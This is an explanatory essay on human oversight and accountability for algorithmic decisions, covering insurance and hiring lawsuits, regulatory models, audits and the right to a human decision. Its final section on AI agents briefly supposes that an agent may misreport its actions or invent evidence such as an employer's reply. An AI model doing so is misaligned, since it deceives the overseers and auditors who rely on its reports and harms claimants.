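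### Explaining the result or assigning the blame

Chiodo and colleagues argue that the way a system involves people affects how easily anyone can assign responsibility for its results. They use computability theory, the study of which problems a machine can solve, and treat the human as an outside source that the machine can consult. They count only "real" questions, meaning those whose answers can change the result. This gives three classes of design:

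- **Trivial monitoring:** The machine works out its result alone, and the person can only let it finish or stop it.
- **Endpoint action:** The machine does its part, then asks the person one real question, and the answer is the final result.
- **Involved interaction:** The machine and the person go back and forth, with more than one real question before the result.

A bank clerk who can only halt a lending program's decision is a trivial monitor. If the program presents its analysis and the clerk chooses between a full loan, a smaller loan and a refusal, that is endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the program might ask the clerk whether a missed payment had a good reason, recalculate, and then ask whether the applicant's new job is permanent.

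A program can ask a clerk many questions and still leave the clerk as only a monitor, if it would refuse the loan whatever the clerk answered. Outsiders can also find it difficult to tell the classes apart. In theory, answering 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent to making one choice from a list of about a million options, but a person can manage only the questions.

Chiodo and colleagues find an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility for it. In the two simpler designs, it is easy to see what the person did, but the software's part remains a single black box. In an involved interaction, every real question reveals something about what the software is doing, so a record of the exchange helps explain the result. But if the clerk answered eight questions and the program recalculated after each, nobody may be able to tell which answer or calculation led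 to a wrongful refusal.

Chiodo and colleagues define the three classes mathematically, but they support the trade-off with ordinary argument rather than a proof. The trade-off is also much less of a problem if one organisation is liable for the whole process. If the bank answers for all 16 steps, the applicant doesn't need to know which one went wrong. The clear attribution in the simpler designs can also mislead. It was obvious what Uber's employee had failed to do, but that failure only partly explained the crash. Chiodo and colleagues also warn against making the person a scapegoat.

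British asbestos cases are one suggested model for dealing with harm that nobody can trace to a single cause. Several employers had exposed the same workers to asbestos, and those who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, could not prove whose fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable only in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the responsible employers.

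The choice between these rules would also matter for hybrid decisions. Suppose a bank's wrongful refusal costs an applicant £10,000, and a court attributes 60 percent of the responsibility to a software company that has since gone bankrupt. The bank would have to pay the applicant only £4,000 under the proportional rule, but all £10,000 under Parliament's rule.

### Two insurers and their doctors

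In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, were refusing claims in batches without opening patients' files. Software had picked out the claims because the treatment didn't match Cigna's list of covered diagnoses. According to internal records ProPublica obtained, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

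At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full-time for the two months. The doctors did well on two of Wagner's criteria, because they were highly qualified and had the authority to approve a claim. But nobody can weigh medical evidence in 1.2 seconds or without opening the file.

Patients sued Cigna, not the individual doctors. The patients rely partly on Cigna's promise in its health plans that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna says the process is simple code matching, not AI, and that it speeds up payment. It also says the process doesn't prevent anyone from getting care because it takes place after treatment, but a patient whose claim Cigna refuses may have to pay the bill. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the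 case to continue, without deciding whether the reviews were lawful.

UnitedHealth faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need after a hospital stay. The case concerns older people with Medicare Advantage, a privately run form of public health insurance, and could involve thousands of them in 21 states, according to Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict to overrule patients' doctors and cut off care. UnitedHealth replies that the program is only a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions.

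In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the plaintiffs are relying on the company's own promise of a human decision. An insurer that cites its doctors in its defence must be prepared for questions about what those doctors did.

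The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed, according to Zachary (2026) in *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*. As in online moderation, this overturn rate is not an error rate, although social media posts have claimed that the AI has a 90 percent error rate, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, according to the complaint.

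In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict, and the case was still pending in late September. Records of how often staff departed from the program's estimates, and what happened to those who did, would be better evidence than either side's description of the program.

### Can the software company be liable?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, an American company, to handle applications. He got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

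Workday argued that the federal laws on employment discrimination did not cover it because it only supplied software. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 2024). These laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. Workday could be liable as an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had handed over to it their traditional job of rejecting applicants or advancing them to an interview, even though software did the work instead of a person.

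Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers use it without knowing this. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they did not know, so if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be.

The ruling has limits. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the company that sold the spreadsheet isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally and rejected the argument that it was an employment agency. At that stage, she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true.

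The ruling also doesn't release employers, who can't avoid liability by delegating their hiring. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, goes further and bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim as a group. Mobley had to meet only a low bar at that point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In June 2026 she let further claims proceed, including one that the software penalises signs of disability such as gaps in employment history. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at qualifications, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026).

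On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse Mobley's request for wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them, and that the customer's recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. It argues that the court would therefore have to examine each job separately to decide whether Workday had acted as an agent.

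Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever assessed most of the 15,000. Applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is relevant to causation, but most job applications fail anyway, so similar reports would not rule out a difference in how often the two groups of employers rejected older people. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

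If Workday wins on this point, applicants may have to sue employers one at a time over software that more than 11,500 organisations use. Few could afford that, and no single employer's records would show whether the same tool had rejected the same person 100 times.

### Should designers and buyers pay?

Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that American law often lets a company use a person as a "liability shield". A victim who sues for negligence has to show what the developer did wrong and that this caused the harm, which is difficult if the software is opaque. Courts may not treat software without a physical form as a product. Companies can also use contracts and manuals to make the user responsible for supervising the software, then blame the user for supervising it badly.

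Tschider's main example is Tesla, whose manual told drivers to stay alert and keep their hands on the wheel even when the car was steering itself. Tesla had defeated most crash lawsuits by pointing to the driver's duties. But in 2025, after Tschider's article appeared, a Florida jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal crash and the driver 67 percent. Courts can therefore divide blame under existing law, at least when there is a physical product and an obvious injury.

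Tschider proposes a US statute that would move liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it, who design, test and buy the software. Developers would have to build and test it responsibly and keep their design documents for at least ten years. A company could count a human in the loop as a safety measure only if it showed that it had designed the system thoroughly for that person's use. Organisations that license software would have to assess its risks, and would be liable for the risks they knew about and accepted, or for all of them if they made no assessment. Individual users would be liable only for reckless or intentional misuse, and injured people could sue.

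The strongest reason for this approach is that designers and buyers can prevent errors that a reviewer can't. A clerk can't retrain a model or hire more clerks. If the bank has to pay for wrongful refusals whether or not a clerk confirmed them, it also gains nothing by adding a clerk who has no time to read the files.

A software company can't control everything either, and it may not know what threshold the bank has set or how long the clerks have for each file. It would be reasonable to hold the software company responsible for a program that mixes up people's names, and the bank for a workload that stops clerks from noticing the mistake. Since the applicant can't see which of these caused the refusal, the simplest solution is to let them claim the full amount from the bank and leave the bank to recover a share from the software company. The contract between the two companies might limit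 what the bank can recover, but the bank, unlike the applicant, can negotiate its terms.

The argument for holding a named person responsible is that victims often want an explanation as well as money. A company that treats compensation as an ordinary business expense may pay without explaining anything. But a rejected applicant can ask a clerk what the bank considered, point out the mistake and hear someone admit it. A clerk who knows this may happen also has a reason to read the file.

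The person who explains a decision doesn't have to be liable for it. A bank could give each rejected applicant the name of a clerk who can explain the refusal and reverse it, while the bank pays for any error. Making the clerk personally liable might lead to worse decisions. Albright's study of bail judges suggests that people follow an algorithm's recommendation partly because it shields them from blame, and a clerk who could lose their savings would have more reason to do whatever seemed safest for them.

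Some reviewers deserve personal blame. A clerk who deliberately rejects applicants of a particular ethnicity can't reasonably blame the software or the workload. A doctor who signs hundreds of claim denials an hour without opening a file is a harder case. Doctors have professional duties that an employer can't cancel, and they can refuse to sign. But an insurer that plans for 1.2 seconds per claim could replace a doctor who refused with one who would sign, so disciplining the doctor alone wouldn't protect the next patient.

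## Can an organisation be held to account without a person in every case?

A health insurer that disciplines one doctor for signing denials without reading them still has the same software and workload. Several legal scholars therefore want the law to regulate the whole arrangement, including the software, the working conditions and the managers who set them, not just the reviewer. An organisation would then answer for how well its decisions turn out, even if software made most of them alone. But the people affected may still want a person to look at their own case.

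### The MABA-MABA trap

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what people and machines each do better. He judged machines better at routine, repetitive work and people better at improvising. Engineers nicknamed this way of dividing tasks MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers still expect adding a person to software to combine the strengths of both. Software is fast and consistent but handles unusual cases badly, while people are flexible but slow and erratic. They call this the MABA-MABA trap, because the person and the software also affect each other, and the combination can have the weaknesses of both. A benefits office might buy software for its consistency, then lose that consistency when caseworkers override it for different reasons. If the caseworkers are also too rushed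 to consider unusual circumstances, the office gains no flexibility either.

The partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 shows how such a combination can fail. The operators mistakenly uncovered the reactor's core while relying on a misleading control panel. One instrument showed that an open valve was closed, and none measured whether water covered the core. Replacing the operators would have left the same panel in place.

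### Rules for trains, reactors and medical devices

Crootof and colleagues describe three American regulators that already treat people and machines as one system. The railway regulator has the most detailed rules. Designers of systems that stop a train automatically must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, explain the system's automatic actions promptly, and use no more than seven colours in its messages. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience.

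The nuclear regulator's rules are more general, but they refer to guidelines that run to 563 pages. The Food and Drug Administration leaves more to the manufacturer. It requires makers of certain medical devices to test whether the intended users can operate the devices effectively. It also tells manufacturers in its guidance to consider the surroundings, such as whether a room is too noisy for anyone to hear the device.

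The railway practice of recording assumptions would suit a benefits office. Before using its software, the office would have to write down its assumptions, for example that caseworkers spend 20 minutes on each file and catch 40 percent of the software's errors. If caseworkers actually spent three minutes and caught 10 percent, the office would have to change its plan and could not simply blame them.

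Good design can't remove every obstacle. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing certain drugs, including opioids. The company behind the algorithm insists that its score doesn't replace the doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Only a change in the doctor's incentives would solve that problem.

These regulators also have the advantage that a train crash is easy to recognise. Crootof and colleagues doubt that anyone could measure as clearly whether a reviewer had protected someone's dignity or right to equal treatment. They also criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act for dividing duties between provider and deployer, so that nobody was responsible for the combination of human and algorithm. The final Act gives the deployer more duties but keeps the division.

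### Proof before adoption

Green would make government agencies justify an algorithm before using it in high-stakes decisions. In the first stage, the agency would write a report on whether it should use the algorithm at all. The law would prohibit some uses however accurate the software was, and Green mentions facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates. For other uses, the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

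| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit |

Checking a claimant's age against a register needs little discretion, while deciding whether a child can safely stay with a parent needs a great deal. An algorithm counts as trustworthy only if it has passed tests for the task in question and outsiders can examine its code and training data. The evidence must be stronger when the stakes are higher.

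If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would also have to show that they can oversee it. It would first run quick experiments on laypeople, then test the staff who would use the algorithm. It could adopt the algorithm only if the results suggested that decisions would improve, and would have to keep monitoring it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. None of the 41 policies in Green's survey required agencies to test how people and an algorithm work together before using it.

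In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or a democratically accountable body reviews it and decides whether to approve the algorithm. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal and must consider the public's comments. If an algorithm later caused harm, people could ask why the agency's leaders had adopted it before asking whether a clerk had paid attention.

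Under this proposal, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) would have had to show that caseworkers who can't see the fraud score still catch the model's mistakes. It would also have had to disclose the code, and an anti-fraud department could reasonably fear that this would help fraudsters avoid detection. Independent auditors could examine the code in confidence and publish their results, but that would not meet Green's standard of transparency.

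Democratic review also has limits. A council may approve a tool that most voters like but that harms a minority, which is one argument for some outright prohibitions. Laboratory tests leave out caseloads and pressure from managers, so later monitoring may reveal more than the experiments.

### Supervising posts or systems

Green's proposal covers public bodies, but the law could also supervise a private platform's whole system of moderation. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argued that enforcing rules on a very large platform is a matter of probability and will always involve mistakes. A platform can therefore choose which kind of mistake to risk more often.

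Douek's *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) criticises lawmakers for treating moderation like a court that applies rules to one post after another. On that view, giving users more rights of appeal is the natural way to improve accountability. Douek calls the result "accountability theatre", because platforms make the most important decisions before any individual case arises. Lowering the threshold for automatic removal, for example, can affect millions of posts at once. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, Douek's remedies include disclosing data, auditing systems, and keeping moderation officers separate from departments with conflicting interests. An advertising department, for instance, would lose money if the platform blocked more scams.

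In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick (2023) replies that other scholars never held the simple picture that Douek attacks. Klonick also objects to presenting the two approaches as alternatives, because individual decisions are part of the system and understanding it requires studying them too. Treating individual decisions as a distraction could undo procedural protections for users that scholars and advocates worked hard to win.

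Evidence from Europe partly supports both arguments. Over two years, platforms reversed about 50 million decisions after users complained, which gave real redress to the people who got their posts back. But complaints alone can't show how many mistakes the platforms made, so someone would still have to audit the system.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) combines both approaches by letting users complain and requiring the largest platforms to assess the risks they create. Eder (2024), in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, notes that the law describes these assessments only in broad terms and proposes how to carry them out. If the European Commission is right about Meta's scam advertisements, such assessments can also be done just for show.

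Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman apply the systems approach to complaints in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024). Article 20(6) of the DSA requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The law's preamble says that complaint *systems* must be subject to human review, so Griffin and Stallman conclude that a person need not read every complaint. Experts could review representative samples, find out why the software made mistakes and correct it. If the software repeatedly misclassified news about terrorism as terrorist propaganda, the experts would identify the features that distinguish the two.

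Griffin and Stallman also have practical reasons for this reading. They expect that giving overworked moderators more complaints would mainly lead to more rubber-stamping, and they don't believe that a quick glance from a badly paid worker protects anyone's dignity. But they think people who lose a whole account should generally be able to appeal to a person who will communicate with them, unless the account was, for example, spam or a duplicate.

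Their reading is plausible but not secure, because the words "not solely" in Article 20(6) apply to decisions. Suppose software rejects a user's complaint, and experts later review a sample that doesn't include it. The review may improve future decisions, but this user's complaint still seems to have received only an automated decision.

### Choosing what people check

An organisation that no longer has a person check every case can use a confidence threshold, as platforms do, to send people only the uncertain ones.

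Reviewers may prefer not to check every case. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants often checked every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. They had only 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each, so the time limit probably explains some of their frustration.

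If caseworkers review only the cases where the software's confidence score falls below a threshold, they miss errors that have high scores. For example, a program may match an applicant to a bankrupt person of the same name with a confidence score of 99 percent, so a caseworker would never see the file.

Planted test cases show how well reviewers do with the cases they see. The office adds files with known answers to the queue and attaches wrong recommendations to some of them. If reviewers correct 40 of 100 wrong recommendations, they probably catch between 30 and 50 percent of such errors. Planted files with correct recommendations show how often reviewers reverse a right answer. The two figures indicate whether review reduces or increases errors. But reviewers may recognise the planted files and take extra care, and the office can only test for errors it has thought of.

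A log of overrides takes less work because it records decisions that staff make anyway. It can reveal a caseworker who overrides the software mostly in favour of one group, or a type of claim on which every caseworker disagrees with the software. It can't show whether the caseworker or the software was right, so someone has to examine at least some of the cases.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing oversight between people with different jobs. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer might watch for declining performance across many patients, and a compliance officer might enforce the rules. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a hospital could not use the number of reports a radiologist had approved to prove that its oversight worked.

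### An audit of 400 decisions

Random audits cover what these other checks miss, including errors that the software made with confidence and errors that nobody appealed. Suppose an office decides 100,000 claims a year and, unknown to it, gets 5 percent of them wrong. Auditors pick 400 decisions at random and examine each one thoroughly. On average they will find 20 errors. The usual formula for the margin of error, at 95 percent confidence, is:

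margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the true error rate and *n* is the number of decisions in the sample. With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 400, the margin is about 0.021, so about 95 in 100 such audits would give an estimate between roughly 3 and 7 percent. The table assumes that each file takes half an hour.

| Decisions audited | Margin of error | Errors found on average | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
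| 100 | 4.3 points | 5 of 5,000 | 50 hours |
| 400 | 2.1 points | 20 of 5,000 | 200 hours |
| 1,600 | 1.1 points | 80 of 5,000 | 800 hours |

If staff confirmed all 100,000 recommendations at three minutes each, they would spend 5,000 hours, and the office would still not know its error rate. The audit of 400 takes 200 hours and gives a fair estimate of that rate, but it corrects only about 20 decisions and leaves about 4,980 people with a wrong result.

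The office can help more of them if it looks for what caused the errors. Suppose 12 of the 20 errors happened because the software misread payslips from people with two jobs. That suggests around 3,000 similar errors over the year, though the true number could easily be 1,500 or 4,500. The office could then fix the software and reopen every claim from someone with two jobs.

An audit can still miss errors that affect a small group. If 2 percent of claimants need an interpreter, a sample of 400 will include about eight of them. Even if the software got a quarter of their claims wrong, the audit would have a one in ten chance of finding no errors among those eight. Auditors who want to protect such a group have to sample more of its members.

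An audit holds an organisation to account only if somebody can act on its findings. If managers choose the files, define what counts as an error and keep the results to themselves, the audit is just internal quality control. A regulator could choose the sample, publish the error rate and order the office to reopen cases.

### The claim to a human decision

Suppose the office refuses a woman's claim and tells her that 95 percent of its decisions are correct, according to an independent audit. She wants to know whether hers is one of the other 5 percent, and she can't learn this from the audit unless her file was in the sample. She may also want someone to explain the refusal and listen to her reply.

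Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) rejects a general right to have a person decide. Huq considers whether such a right would improve accuracy, let people take part and hear reasons, make the state's reasoning more specific to each person, or prevent wider social harm, and concludes that none of these justifies the right in general. Human minds are opaque too, and an official may think of a reason only after making the decision. Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court if a tool was discriminatory or unfair.

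Despite such objections, many governments support a right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed one. Many of the endorsements appear in ethics guidelines, which generally don't give anyone a claim they could take to court. The paper distinguishes three forms of the right, which would have very different effects in a benefits office:

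- **Contesting a decision:** Software decides first, and a person reconsiders the result on request. The office needs staff only for the people who ask, but those who don't ask get no human decision.
- **Opting out:** A claimant can choose a human decision-maker from the start. The office has to keep enough trained caseworkers for an unpredictable number of people.
- **Excluding machines:** Only people may make certain decisions. France, for instance, bans automated decisions by courts. Everyone gets a human decision, but perhaps a slower and less consistent one.

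The argument from reasons does not necessarily require a human decision. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice required a company to explain an automated result. Even if no person had decided her claim, the woman could learn that the office had refused it because her income was £40 above the limit.

Her reply is harder for an automated system to handle. She might say that the £40 was a gift for her mother's funeral. If the rules don't mention such gifts, someone has to decide whether to make an exception and be able to justify the decision. Binns's argument for individual justice is strongest in cases like this. A language model could interpret her letter, but the office would still have to give someone the authority to make the exception and the responsibility for it.

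Audits and individual review can therefore serve different purposes. Crootof and colleagues suggest audits and performance standards for correcting errors, disclosure for giving reasons, and a right to contest decisions for protecting dignity. An office could have time for all of these. If 2 percent of its 100,000 claimants asked for a half-hour review, the reviews would take 1,000 hours. The audit of 400 files would bring the total to 1,200 hours, less than a quarter of the time needed to confirm every recommendation at three minutes each.

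Even a right to contest a decision can protect people less than it seems to. The 2026 paper warns that the line between human and AI decisions is not always clear and that hybrid decision-makers will blur it further. A caseworker reviewing the woman's claim might use a language model to summarise her letter and draft the answer. Colorado's ban on using AI in such reviews avoids this problem but makes each review slower.

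### When software takes many steps

AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal, make it even harder to involve a person in every decision. An agent handling a benefit claim might search records, email an employer, calculate an income and write to the claimant. If each claim took 60 steps and a caseworker spent ten seconds approving each step, 50 claims would require 3,000 approvals and take more than eight hours.

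In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) report that people who face repeated requests for approval stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also think Bainbridge's warning about lost skills applies to agents, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of their evidence about agents comes from programmers who supervise coding software and may not apply equally to caseworkers. But caseworkers would face the same basic problem, because an agent can produce information faster than a person can read it.

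Mitchell and colleagues would still keep the overseer. Nobody can test every sequence of steps in advance, and someone who sees only the final result may miss how the agent went wrong. They want developers to build in pauses at chosen points and help the overseer catch up with what the agent has done. They also want organisations to rotate staff, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in practice. A benefits office could keep caseworkers in practice by having them decide some claims without the agent.

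The office could let the agent gather records freely but make it stop before refusing a claim or changing someone's bank details. The caseworker would then make a few important decisions instead of approving 60 steps. To make them well, the caseworker needs to see the evidence itself, such as the employer's email, because an agent may misreport what it found or did.

Auditors need that evidence as well. A refusal letter can be clear, polite and consistent with the rules even if the agent invented the employer's reply. An auditor who compared the letter only with the agent's own summary would count the decision as correct.
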